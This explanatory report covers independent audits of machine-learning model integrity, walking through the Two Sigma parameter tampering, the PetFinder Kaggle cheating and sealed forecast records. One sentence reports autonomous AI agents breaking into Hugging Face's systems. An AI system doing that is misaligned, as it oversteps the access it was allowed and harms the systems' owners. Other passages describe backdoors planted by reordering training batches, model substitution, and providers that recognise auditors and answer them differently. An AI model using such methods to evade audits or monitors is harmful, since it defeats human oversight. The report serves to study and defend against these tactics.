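# Independent audits of machine-learning model integrity: detecting tampered predictions, models and training records

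## What an integrity audit checks and what the auditor must be able to see

Machine-learning models now produce many of the predictions that people act on, from tomorrow's electricity demand to the chance that a borrower will default. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are stored numbers (called weights in a neural network) that training has fitted to past data. Anyone who changes a few of these numbers changes the predictions, and the service can still look the same as before.

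An integrity audit checks for secret or unauthorised changes. The auditor asks whether the model in use is the approved one, whether the published predictions are its unaltered outputs, and whether the training data and records are what the provider (the organisation that runs the model and is responsible for it) says they are. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that an audit produces information for others to act on but does not by itself make anyone accountable. The value of that information depends on the auditor's independence, methods and access. Access is a particular problem in integrity audits because the party that tampered may also influence what the auditor can see.

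### From training data to the published record

Suppose a consultancy sells power traders a forecast each evening of the next day's peak electricity demand. Its forecast for 12 January is 41,200 megawatts. To build the model, the firm collected years of demand and temperature readings, its engineers wrote code and chose settings, and a training run used all of these to produce the model's parameters. On the evening of 11 January, the model took in fresh temperature readings and computed the forecast. The firm's website served it to subscribers, and a public archive will later show how accurate the forecasts were.

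Someone can tamper with any stage of this chain. At the start, they can add false readings to the training data or remove inconvenient ones, which security researchers call poisoning. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's doctoral thesis on auditing deceptive providers, cites an attack that plants behaviour of the attacker's choosing without changing any data, by reordering the batches in which the training program reads the data. Planted behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose is called a backdoor.

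Someone can also tamper with the code or settings, for example by adding one line that lowers every Monday forecast by two per cent. They can overwrite the parameters after training, as happened at the hedge fund Two Sigma, where altered parameters ended up in live forecasting models. Or they can leave the model unchanged and falsify an input, such as a thermometer reading, which produces a false forecast.

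When serving predictions to customers, a provider can use a different model from the one it named, which is called model substitution. Godinot notes that large models are expensive to run, so a provider saves money by secretly serving a compressed version. The output also usually passes through filters and business rules, and a changed rule can do as much damage as a changed model. Finally, somebody can alter the archive, replacing 41,200 with a better number on the 13th. Confirming the model's parameters does not rule out any of these changes.

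Integrity is separate from accuracy. An intact model could underestimate demand on 12 January by 2,800 megawatts because a cold snap unlike anything in its training data pushed demand to 44,000. A model can also become less accurate without tampering as conditions move away from those in its training data. And someone can make a forecast look perfect by rewriting it the next day to match the outcome. A poor record is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a good record does little to rule it out, because some people tamper in order to produce one. A sudden change in the pattern of errors still gives the auditor a place to start looking.

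### Insider, outside attacker, provider

How far an auditor can rely on the provider's own records depends on who is suspected of tampering. An insider, such as an engineer whose bonus depends on one model's results, usually acts against the employer's wishes. The provider therefore has a strong reason to find the change, and can hand over access records and backups that the insider could not edit. The same is largely true of an outside attack, although a firm may prefer to keep a break-in quiet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that such a company can protect its public interface well while leaving its training machines and parameter storage exposed. An auditor who tested only the interface would miss this weakness.

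Those same records are much weaker evidence when the suspect is the provider. Godinot defines an audit as manipulated if h_user(x), the answer a customer gets to input x, differs from h_auditor(x), the answer the auditor gets, for even one x. The provider only has to recognise the auditor, for instance by an internet address, a well-known test dataset or a distinctive pattern of queries. One of the thesis's examples is Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in 2025. Observers caught the company using a version tuned to please human judges on the ranking site LMArena, while it released a different version to the public. Meta never conceded this, and Godinot makes no claim about its intentions.

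Even genuine data can mislead an auditor. Godinot cites proofs that a provider can easily choose a subset of its data on which a failing model appears to pass, and which a standard statistical test cannot distinguish from the whole. Full access still leaves open the question of "how would the auditor know if they are not in a sandbox?" A provider's log is weak evidence in its defence, because the provider wrote it and could rewrite it, but the log can still incriminate the provider if its entries contradict each other or something a customer kept.

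### Who audits, and with what access

Auditors in other industries classify audits by who performs them. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines a first-party audit as an internal one. A second-party audit is an organisation's audit of a supplier or another outside party in which it has an interest. A third-party audit is for certification, accreditation or a legal requirement. For the electricity forecast, the auditors would be the consultancy's own risk team, a power company that buys the forecasts, and a certification body or regulator, respectively.

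Sources disagree on how to classify a consultant whom the provider hires. *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, from the American standards institute ANSI, counts consultants as first-party auditors when they act on the organisation's behalf and for its own purposes. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European AI rules, classes the developer's contractors, including the big accountancy firms, as second parties. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) says that some people would call the same consultant a third party, but that the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

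In the wide sense, a third-party audit is a check by someone who is neither the provider nor its customer and who reports a verdict that others can use. This definition includes hired firms, whose fee is still a reason for caution. A reader of an audit report therefore learns more from asking who paid for the audit than from the label "third-party".

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines three levels of access by what an investigator holds. Black-box access means inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. Grey-box access adds the records of the running service, such as logs and the standing instructions given to the model. White-box access covers the parameters, the training data, and the code, settings and intermediate model copies from training. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access and needs the model holder's cooperation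 to get more, even when the holder is the suspect.

Brundage and colleagues extend the scale to include access to people and premises, and they list what the auditor could still miss at each of four levels of assurance.

| Assurance | What the auditor gets | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Limited (weeks) | Black-box queries to several versions, output scores, some internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
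| Moderate (months) | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| High (years) | Parameters, training data, computing records, the right to examine any system | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion, doctored hardware |
| Very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Wholly new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

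Only auditors working at the moderate level or above verify that the model they examined is the one in use, which is the central question of an integrity audit. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance and $1 million or more for moderate assurance. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

An auditor may learn little about tampering from a model's outputs alone. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. They measured how well a detector could tell swapped responses from honest ones using AUROC, the chance that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so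 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the detector saw only the yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's inner layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

A bare "yes" does not show which input produced it, and the detector had nothing to compare it with. An auditor with a trusted copy of each classifier could have caught every swap by running the query again, because the developer in the experiment always chose an input with the opposite answer.

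In practice, providers negotiate how much access auditors get. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

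### Sealing a forecast before the event

A provider can rewrite its own files, so an auditor wants it to commit to their contents early, before anyone knows which version of events would favor it. Cryptography makes this possible with little computation.

On the evening of 11 January the consultancy writes a small file containing the date, its forecast of 41,200 and a long random string. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing 41,200 to 41,300 would produce a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file that has the same one. The firm publishes the hash and shares the file only with its subscribers. This is called a commitment, and it means the firm can no longer change its forecast, while outsiders have learned nothing about it. The random string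 is needed because plausible forecasts number only in the thousands, and without it a rival could hash every one of them and look for the match.

The firm also attaches a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature makes it hard for the firm to claim later that somebody else posted the fingerprint. On 13 January the firm releases the file. Anyone can then hash it, compare the result with the fingerprint from the 11th, and confirm that the sealed number was 41,200.

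The firm could still cheat by sealing twenty forecasts, from 38,000 to 47,500 megawatts, and opening only the one that came closest. The remedy is an append-only log, a public list that accepts new entries but allows no edits or deletions. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so removing one changes every later hash, and anyone who recorded a later hash can detect the change. If the firm has said in advance which log counts, outsiders can see how many forecasts it sealed that evening.

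All this shows only that the file existed by that evening and has not changed since. An employee could still have typed 41,200 by hand. To check that the approved model produced the number, an auditor can replay the prediction by running the same input through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results. The provider can instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly. This proof does not reveal private inputs such as the parameters. A third option is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software and model it is running.

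### How many predictions to check

Checking every prediction is often too expensive, so auditors sample. Suppose someone altered a share p of the predictions, and the auditor picks n at random and checks each one perfectly. A single pick is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one altered prediction is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

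If 1% of items have been tampered with, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the same arithmetic in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* for files on a server that the owner does not trust. If 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are corrupt, checking 460 random blocks will reveal the corruption with a probability above 99%. For a given percentage of corrupt blocks, this probability depends on the number of blocks checked and hardly at all on the size of the file.

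Rare tampering is much harder to catch. At p = 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance of detection. If only one forecast in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their basic scheme and address it with redundant storage, which lets the owner restore small losses. But a cheat may need only one false forecast, and redundant storage can't undo the harm because a trader who acted on that forecast has already lost the money.

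The formula also depends on three conditions that a dishonest provider will try to undermine. First, the sample must be random, and the auditor should draw it only after the provider has committed to its records, because a provider who can guess the dates will clean up those records first. Second, the list of forecasts must be complete, since a missing forecast can never be sampled; an append-only log helps with that. Third, the auditor needs a trusted reference, because if the provider supplies an altered copy of the model for the replay, the altered predictions will match it. A hash of the parameters, published on the day of approval, guards against a later switch, but not against a model that was already corrupt on that day.

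Real checks are rarely perfect either. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the auditor has to decide how large a mismatch to flag. The false-alarm rate (the false positive rate in machine-learning papers) is the chance that the test flags an honest provider, and power (the true positive rate) is the chance that it flags one that tampered. Flagging smaller mismatches raises both rates.

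The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a spurious mismatch and the auditor raises the alarm at the first one, the same formula gives an honest provider a 95% chance of being falsely accused over 300 checks. To hold the overall rate at 5%, the auditor must reduce the false-alarm rate of each check to about one in 6,000 or wait for several mismatches before raising the alarm. If a check recognises an altered prediction only half the time, the earlier 95% chance of detection drops to 78%.

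When tampering is rare, even a good test can flag more honest providers than dishonest ones. Suppose 5 providers in 100 tamper, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, it will flag four providers that tampered and nearly five that did not. A flag from such a test is therefore a reason to demand deeper access before anyone publishes a verdict.

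## Two Sigma: altered parameters in live forecasting models

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades largely on the forecasts of computer models. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one of its modellers secretly changed the parameters of fourteen models that were already guiding trades with clients' money. The main account is a January 2025 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Two Sigma Investments, LP and Two Sigma Advisers, LP*. The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them.

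The SEC did not name the modeller in that order. In September 2025 it sued a former employee, Jian Wu, over the changes, and federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against him on the same day. Claims that appear only in those two cases are still allegations.

### Protected code and open parameters

Two Sigma stored its models' code in a protected file, the "Jar", and their large parameters in a database, celFS, where many employees could overwrite them. A model needed both to produce a forecast, so someone could change its forecasts by editing the parameters in celFS without changing the code.

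A modeller built a new model and tested it on data, and the firm approved it before releasing it for live trading. Changes to a live model also needed approval, and modellers could file a ticket to request one. But these approvals only worked if the live model stayed the same as the approved version. The Jar gave some assurance of that for the code. For parameters in celFS, the firm relied on its staff to follow the procedure, because anyone with write access could skip it.

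By March 2019, more than two and a half years before the first change, employees had warned that numerous colleagues had unfettered access to the celFS database. The firm took four years to deal with the problem, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). An outside auditor asking in 2020 who could write to celFS would have found the same weakness, and might also have been ignored.

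### What a decorrelation parameter does

The modeller began by editing parameters directly in celFS. Many of these edits set a "decorrelation" parameter to zero. Later he filed change tickets, but nobody reviewed them.

Decorrelation matters because a firm that already trades on one good forecast gains little from a second that repeats it. The firm therefore wants to remove from a new model's forecasts whatever its existing models already predict.

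A toy example shows the mechanism, though it is not Two Sigma's formula. Suppose an old model gives each stock a score X and a new model gives it a score Y. Both scores are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Before issuing its forecast, the new model subtracts a share k of the old score:

Z = Y − kX

The covariance between Z and X is 0.6 − k. Setting k to 0.6 makes the correlation zero, so the new forecast no longer moves with the old one. If someone changes k to zero, the model subtracts nothing, so Z equals Y and the correlation returns to 0.6.

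Suppose the old model scores a stock at +2.0 and the new one scores it at +1.5. With k at 0.6, the new model's forecast is 1.5 − (0.6 × 2.0), or +0.3, and a fund that adds the two forecasts acts on a total of 2.3. With k at zero, the total is 3.5, and the fund buys about 50% more even though it has no new information about the stock.

The same arithmetic shows why a modeller might make such an edit. Suppose trading on the old score earns $5 million a year, and trading on the properly decorrelated score, Y − 0.6X, earns $1 million. Y is the decorrelated score plus 0.6 times the old one, so, ignoring trading costs, trading on Y earns 1 + 0.6 × 5 = $4 million. The edit quadruples the new model's apparent profit, but $3 million of that profit comes from enlarging the old model's trades. The firm could have made that money by staking more on the old model, but firms limit such stakes because any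 forecast can fail. In this example, the typical size of the combined bet rises by about 40%, and the whole increase depends on the old score being right.

In its complaint against Wu, the SEC alleges that he told Two Sigma his models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of the firm's other models (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The SEC alleges that the firm then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended.

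### Gains, losses and a bonus

The SEC found that the changes left some funds more than $400 million better off than they otherwise would have been, and others about $165 million worse off. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million to the funds and accounts that were harmed and agreed to a $90 million civil penalty.

The first press reports, in October 2023, gave slightly different totals of $450 million in gains and $170 million in losses. The Wall Street Journal also reported that some of the gains went to funds in which the firm's own executives and employees invest, while clients bore most of the losses. Matt Levine, who quoted the Journal's story in his Money Stuff column *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* (2023), joked that a modeller who makes a net $280 million might reasonably expect a bigger bonus, but added more seriously that the gains had presumably come from taking extra risk. That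 is plausible, and the toy example supports it. But the net gain did not help clients in the losing funds, who got no share of the winnings, and the clients who came out ahead had their money in trades based on parameters nobody had approved.

Wu did get the bigger bonus. ThinkAdvisor reported that in a court petition of December 2023 he gave his pay as $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021. Prosecutors put his package for 2022 at about $23 million and allege that the altered models inflated it. Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) attributes to Wu an anonymous post from early 2023 on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, which charted a quant's income rising to $23.5 million. A jump of that size would have been a sensible reason to check first the models on which the pay was based, though it is not evidence of tampering.

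### Which audits would have caught it

An auditor who hashed only the Jar would have found nothing in those 21 months. Altering the forecasts did not require changing the code, so the hash would have matched the approved one every day. The auditor would have correctly reported that the code was intact, but this check may be worse than none if readers take "the code is unchanged" to mean "the model is unchanged".

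Hashing the parameters and comparing the hashes with the approval records would have exposed the direct edits, however small. Computers can hash every parameter file each night, so the auditor does not need to sample, which is an advantage when few models are affected. If a firm had 1,000 live models and someone had altered 14, a careful human review of 50 picked at random would include an altered one only about half the time.

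This check would also have suited an outside auditor, because a hash doesn't disclose the parameters, which trading firms guard closely. The firm could have given the auditor a hash of each parameter file on the day of approval, adding a random string before hashing any file whose contents could be guessed. The auditor would also have needed a complete list of the files that each model reads, a way to hash the live copies without relying on the modeller, and a record of who approved what. The reference hashes should not be stored in a database that modellers can edit, since a modeller could then change both a parameter and its reference hash.

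To detect the changes by replaying the models, an auditor would have needed the approved parameters as well as the approved code. A copy that loaded its parameters from celFS would have reproduced the altered forecasts.

The change tickets are harder to audit. An automatic check that only confirms each new hash has a ticket would have passed the later changes, because the tickets existed. The auditor has to confirm that someone other than the author read and approved the ticket before the change went live. It also helps to compare the ticket's description with the actual difference between the old and new files. Neither step takes much mathematical skill, and a missing reviewer is easy to spot once someone looks.

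In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If that is true, some models may have been approved on misleading evidence, which no later hash comparison could reveal. Only someone who reran the approval tests on data they chose themselves could have discovered it.

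### Comparing forecasts instead of files

An auditor who could compare the forecasts of several models still had a good chance of detecting altered parameters without seeing the parameters themselves. In the toy example, the approved correlation between the new forecast and the old one is zero. If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured from 30 independent observations will be above 0.36 or below -0.36 only 5% of the time. If the true correlation is 0.6, the measured correlation will be above 0.36 about 95% of the time.

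A firm with many models has many pairs to compare, so a 5% false-alarm rate on each would give the auditor too many false alarms to investigate. More data mostly solves this. With 100 independent observations, the auditor can raise the threshold to about 0.38, which an untampered pair crosses roughly once in 10,000 tests, and still detect a correlation of 0.6 more than 99% of the time. Because one day's forecasts resemble the next day's and stocks move together, collecting that many independent observations may take much longer than 100 days, though the changes went on for 21 months.

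The method is much less likely to detect a small edit. Lowering k from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the correlation only to about 0.12, which an auditor can't reliably distinguish from zero with 100 observations. Correlations between untampered models also drift as markets change. A high correlation is therefore a reason for the auditor to check the parameter files, where a hash mismatch would show that a file had changed.

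Clients saw only returns, not files or forecasts, and returns are a very poor guide to whether a model has been tampered with. Suppose a fund's annual return typically varies by 10 percentage points around its average, and tampering adds 2 points to that average. The uncertainty in an average over T years is 10 divided by the square root of T, so it takes about 100 years of returns before the extra 2 points amount to twice the uncertainty. A large loss would have prompted questions sooner, but many of the affected funds were making more money than expected, which investors rarely complain about. Levine points out that for a firm seeking returns uncorrelated with its other bets, unusually high returns can be an early sign of trouble, but an auditor would have to know what the models were supposed to do to act on that sign.

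Monitoring of celFS revealed the changes in August 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that top executives became aware of the changes that summer because some trading models were more correlated than expected, and that the changes were traced to Wu. The two accounts are compatible, since the correlations could have raised suspicion and the database could then have shown who had changed what. The firm had both kinds of evidence from the start. If it had begun monitoring celFS when staff raised the alarm in 2019, it could have caught the first edit within days.

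Prosecutors also allege that after the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu made further unauthorised changes to the parameters to hide the earlier ones. If a database stores only the latest value of each parameter, a modeller who restores the approved number erases the evidence of the change, and a later hash check finds no discrepancy. An append-only log of every write would have recorded both the change and the attempt to undo it.

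### Was it a forbidden change or ordinary calibration?

Wu's defence mostly concerns how to interpret the changes. Caixin Global reports that in August 2023 he admitted making changes without approval. In his December petition he called the firm's controls "abysmally weak", blamed the losses on those controls and on reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed the models they had designed without asking anyone. Someone close to the matter had made a related argument to the Journal that October, saying that Wu had changed the models' calibration but not the models themselves.

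This distinction poorly describes what parameters do. Setting k to zero in the toy example changes no code, but it makes a model that added something new largely duplicate the neighbouring model. Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative finance who had no knowledge of Two Sigma's situation, told the Journal that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both calibrations and model changes.

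The claim about common practice deserves more weight because it affects what a hash audit could have proved. If many researchers were quietly adjusting live parameters, the first night's comparison would have produced a long list of mismatches, most from people who did not intend to cheat anyone. The audit would have correctly shown that the firm was running models it had not approved, but it could not have identified one modeller as a fraud. To establish fraud, investigators need evidence of what he knew and what he told his employer, which is the focus of the two court cases.

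A decorrelation setting that a researcher picks by hand should not normally change overnight, but some other parameters change all the time for legitimate reasons, because firms refit their models as new data arrive. A fixed list of approved hashes would flag every refit. For those parameters, the firm has to approve the fitting procedure, including its code and data sources, and the auditor has to rerun the fit and check whether it produces the same numbers. That takes more access and computing than comparing hashes.

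### Departing employees and the cases against Wu

The SEC's order also covers Two Sigma's separation agreements, which required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had already complained to the SEC would have had to lie, reveal the complaint or refuse to sign. The SEC found that this requirement impeded complaints and broke its whistleblower protection rule. Such clauses matter to an outside auditor because employees can know things that comparing files would not reveal. Two Sigma's employees were the first to identify the open database.

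The criminal indictment charges Wu with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each carrying a maximum of 20 years in prison. In the civil case, the SEC is seeking his gains with interest, a penalty and a ban on his working in the investment advice business. The government is also seeking forfeiture of his Manhattan apartment, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). Wu's own petition for the names of employees who had spoken about him to investors and journalists ended in 2024.

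Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and Caixin Global reports that he had returned to China in 2023. By early December 2026, no judgment in either case had been reported. If either case goes to trial, the write history of celFS, if the firm kept it, could help test his account by showing how many other researchers had changed live parameters. The approval records would show how many of them had sought approval first.

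## The PetFinder contest: predictions that did not come from the model

The altered forecasts at Two Sigma all came from a model. In a 2019 contest on Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs machine-learning competitions, the winning team instead copied some of its predictions from the answers.

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, hosted the contest. Contestants used the profiles of shelter animals to predict how quickly each animal would find a home. The site wanted to learn what makes a profile appealing and to build tools from the best entries. On 10 April 2019, PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the winners among 2,000 teams and announced that it would work with them to put their solutions into use. BestPetting, a team of three, won first place and $10,000.

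### Answers disguised as identifiers

Kaggle scored each entry on a test set of animals whose adoption speeds it hid from contestants. But these adoptions had already happened, and traces of them were online. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team BestPetting obtained the answers, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my. The software company DataRobot explains on its blog that the team encoded the answers in what looked like a random identifier for each row of data. When the team's program ran, it decoded some of the identifiers and used the answers in place of its own predictions.

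It is hard to tell how much the cheat raised the team's score, because the reported figures are inconsistent. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1.0 and reports a calculation that the same entry would have scored 0.4275 without the cheat, placing about 100th. It also reports that the team used the true answers for only one pet in ten. Those answers should have closed roughly a tenth of the gap between 0.4275 and a perfect score, raising the score to about 0.48. To reach 0.912, the team would have needed the true answers for about 85% of the pets.

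The lower figure fits better with what PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, said: the team used only some of the answers to keep its score "realistic". A score of 0.912 would hardly have looked realistic in a contest where 0.43 earned about 100th place. On either figure, the team's entry was good but would not have won without the copied answers.

The leaderboard only compares each prediction with the hidden answer, so it could not show whether a model computed a correct prediction or a program looked it up. Testing on more animals from the same set would not have helped, since the team could have had those answers too.

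### The sixth-placed contestant

Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian who was still at school when the contest ended, had come sixth. PetFinder.my lists him among the volunteers who offered to write AI software for the site afterwards. He told Vice that the work was slow because the site wanted to use the winning solutions to improve pet profiles, which took more work than adding a service that predicts adoption speed. He found the hidden answers about nine months after the contest closed, while adapting BestPetting's code. The team had hidden the decoding step inside layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process".

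Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020. It permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, one of its top-ranked competitors, saying the evidence pointed to him as the key party. Pleskov apologised on the team's behalf and said he would return the prize money. He blamed his wish to be first in Kaggle's rankings, a motive that a contest organiser looking only for financial ones might have overlooked.

Minixhofer had the winner's code and data and had to understand them well enough to make them work somewhere else. Nobody had set out to audit the winner. An organiser with the same access could have run some easier checks before paying the prize.

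### Fresh pets, blank columns and a close reading

The organiser could have rerun the winning code on pets that joined the site after the contest closed, whose outcomes nobody could have copied in advance. Suppose an honest model gives the right answer for 40% of pets and copying one answer in ten raises this to 46%. The rate would fall back to 40% on new pets. This drop of 6 percentage points would stand out in a test on 1,000 new pets, where chance typically moves the measured rate by about 1.5 points. The organiser could easily miss it in a test on 100 pets, where chance typically moves the rate by about 5 points. Honest models also tend to do worse on new data, so it would help to run several teams' code on the same new pets and look for one that loses much more accuracy than the others.

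Auditors can check more directly by removing one data source at a time. An identifier is only a label, so blanking it out should barely affect a legitimate model. In the example above, with 1,000 test pets, the program copies 100 answers. The model would have got 40 of those right without copying, so blanking out the identifiers changes the other 60 predictions from right to wrong.

Useful data, by contrast, improves some predictions and spoils others. Even if an honest source improved four out of five of the predictions it changed, the chance of all 60 changes being improvements would be less than two in a million, assuming the changes were independent. A careful cheat could still store the answers in two places, so that removing either one changes nothing. The auditor would then have to remove sources in combination, which quickly becomes laborious.

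Reading the code takes longer, but it can show how the cheating worked. It also gives some evidence of intent, since an honest programmer has little reason to hide an answer table behind innocent function names. The auditor also needs to examine the data the program loads, because BestPetting's answers were stored there. The right method depends on the kind of tampering suspected. Even a perfect reading of the code would have found nothing at Two Sigma, because only the parameters had changed.

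Outsiders cannot do any of this reading if the code stays private. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make all solutions public. The rules already called for open-source solutions, but he pointed out that this governed only the licence and did not oblige anyone to publish the code. Some organisers at least require teams to submit their models. In a 2018 contest, Google Research removed teams that had not done so, including the team in tenth place.

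### Ten sealed forecasts, one opened

Tests of AI forecasters on past events have a similar weakness, though the leak is usually accidental. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on the question of who will win an election and then asked who will win the primaries. The answer to the first question reveals much of the answer to the second. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, a 2026 proposal for checkable forecast records, tests its system on 24 past events with details masked, but acknowledges that masking only partly controls leakage.

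Forecasts of events that have not happened yet avoid the problem because there is no answer to copy. But someone has to keep the record until the outcome is known, and a forecaster could edit a number after learning the result or quietly delete the forecasts that failed. A published hash exposes the edit, but a forecaster can still publish hashes of many forecasts and reveal only the best one, as the electricity consultancy could have done with its twenty.

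Suppose ten candidates are running for the leadership of a party. A week before the vote, a forecaster writes ten files, each naming a different winner, and posts each file's hash in a different place. After the vote, the forecaster reveals only the file that names the actual winner. The hash matches and the date is genuine, but someone who knows nothing about the party could do this every time. After three such elections, the forecaster can show three correct forecasts out of three. Someone who guessed at random and posted only one forecast per election would manage that once in a thousand attempts.

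A numbered register can expose a forecaster who seals ten forecasts and opens only the one that came true. An independent keeper gives each forecast the next number and publishes the list, so readers can see that the forecaster sealed numbers 41 to 50 in the same week. The forecaster could still claim that the nine unopened forecasts were about something else. The simplest rule to prevent this is that every forecast must be opened on a date set when it was sealed, and any left unopened counts as wrong. The forecaster could also hide the other nine by registering each forecast from a different account, so readers should count only forecasts from an account that the forecaster named beforehand.

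The entry numbers give the order of the entries but not their dates. A forecaster who keeps the register could write the entire numbered register the day after the vote and date it a week earlier. An independent timestamping service prevents this by signing each file's hash together with the time it arrived. The signature shows that the file existed by then, but not how many other files existed, so the register is still needed.

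*Sealed Predictions*, by the pseudonymous developer George, describes a web app that follows some of these rules. Each claim opens automatically on its date, and users cannot delete claims, so that they cannot make many similar ones and remove those that turn out wrong. The app still requires trust in its operator, who could decrypt a sealed claim early. This risk would matter for a forecast that moves a market, though it hardly matters for a friendly bet.

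### WorldMonitor's correction

A forecaster can also damage a record without meaning to. WorldMonitor publishes AI-generated forecasts of political and economic events, and in July 2026 its founder published a scorecard for 32 of them. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib (2026) promised not to edit retroactively and to keep the original probabilities of judged forecasts. On 7 October he added a correction, after an audit found that the scoring program had used a later probability instead of the original for some forecasts, counted some forecasts more than once, and recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them. Habib left the July figures on the page and marked them as unreliable.

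The scorecard used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, the squared error is 0.36. If the forecaster later raises the probability to 90% as news comes in and the program scores that forecast instead, the error falls to 0.01. Counting a forecast twice can raise or lower the average, depending on whether the forecast was good.

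This looks like an error rather than fraud. Nothing in the correction suggests intent, and the July figures did not make WorldMonitor look good, since only 13% of the events it had rated between 50% and 60% likely had happened.

Some of the entries behind Habib's published Brier score were wrong, but checking the arithmetic in July would probably have reassured a reader. Habib's table gives the average forecast and the share of events that happened in each probability band, and these imply a Brier score of about 0.21, close to the published 0.202. To find the errors, an auditor would have had to look up the first timestamped probability for each numbered forecast, count it once and check the outcome against the original data.

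Habib also reported that 92 of 124 resolved entries were void because the criteria for judging them were too vague. A less honest forecaster could use vague criteria much like selective opening, declaring failures void after seeing the results, so it is worth sealing the criteria along with the forecast.

### Sealing the pass mark

Researchers in other fields often register their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing the same for predictive models, partly because modellers make choices after seeing the data and unintentionally reuse test data. PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a current attempt to make such registrations checkable. Its developer, Cüneyt Öztürk, explains his motive in *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, written under the username sk8ordie84.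 He tried to reproduce a model's published score of 67% on a programming test, got 54%, and could not tell whether the 67% was the best of several runs.

Before testing a model, its developer writes a short file with the measure (such as accuracy), the pass mark, a hash of the test data, and the seed that fixes the test's random choices. Öztürk's software, falsify, puts the file into a standard form before hashing it, so the same content always gives the same hash. A public registry can add an independent timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. If someone later lowers the pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80, the file's hash no longer matches and the software reports tampering. Developers record honest changes in a new file that links to the old one.

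In one trial, on 11 October 2026, Öztürk's project fixed six pass marks for a test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text. It later reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them. Without the sealed file, readers would have had to trust that nobody had moved the marks to turn some failures into passes.

According to the documentation for falsify, a PRML receipt shows that the file existed by a certain time, but not that the test came afterwards or that the result is true. A provider could run the test on Monday, get 87%, seal a pass mark of 85% on Tuesday and publish both on Friday. Whoever ran the test also supplies the result, so BestPetting could have sealed its pass mark before the test and then met it with copied answers.

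Selective opening is also still possible. Öztürk acknowledges in *falsify-js* that a publisher can register many claims and publish only the favourable ones. The notes for *falsify-inspect*, an adapter for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describe this as a question of conduct that the format cannot settle. The registry makes the whole file public by default, which helps, but its sealed option shows only the hash and the timestamps. Öztürk lists resistance to selective disclosure among the ideas for a later version.

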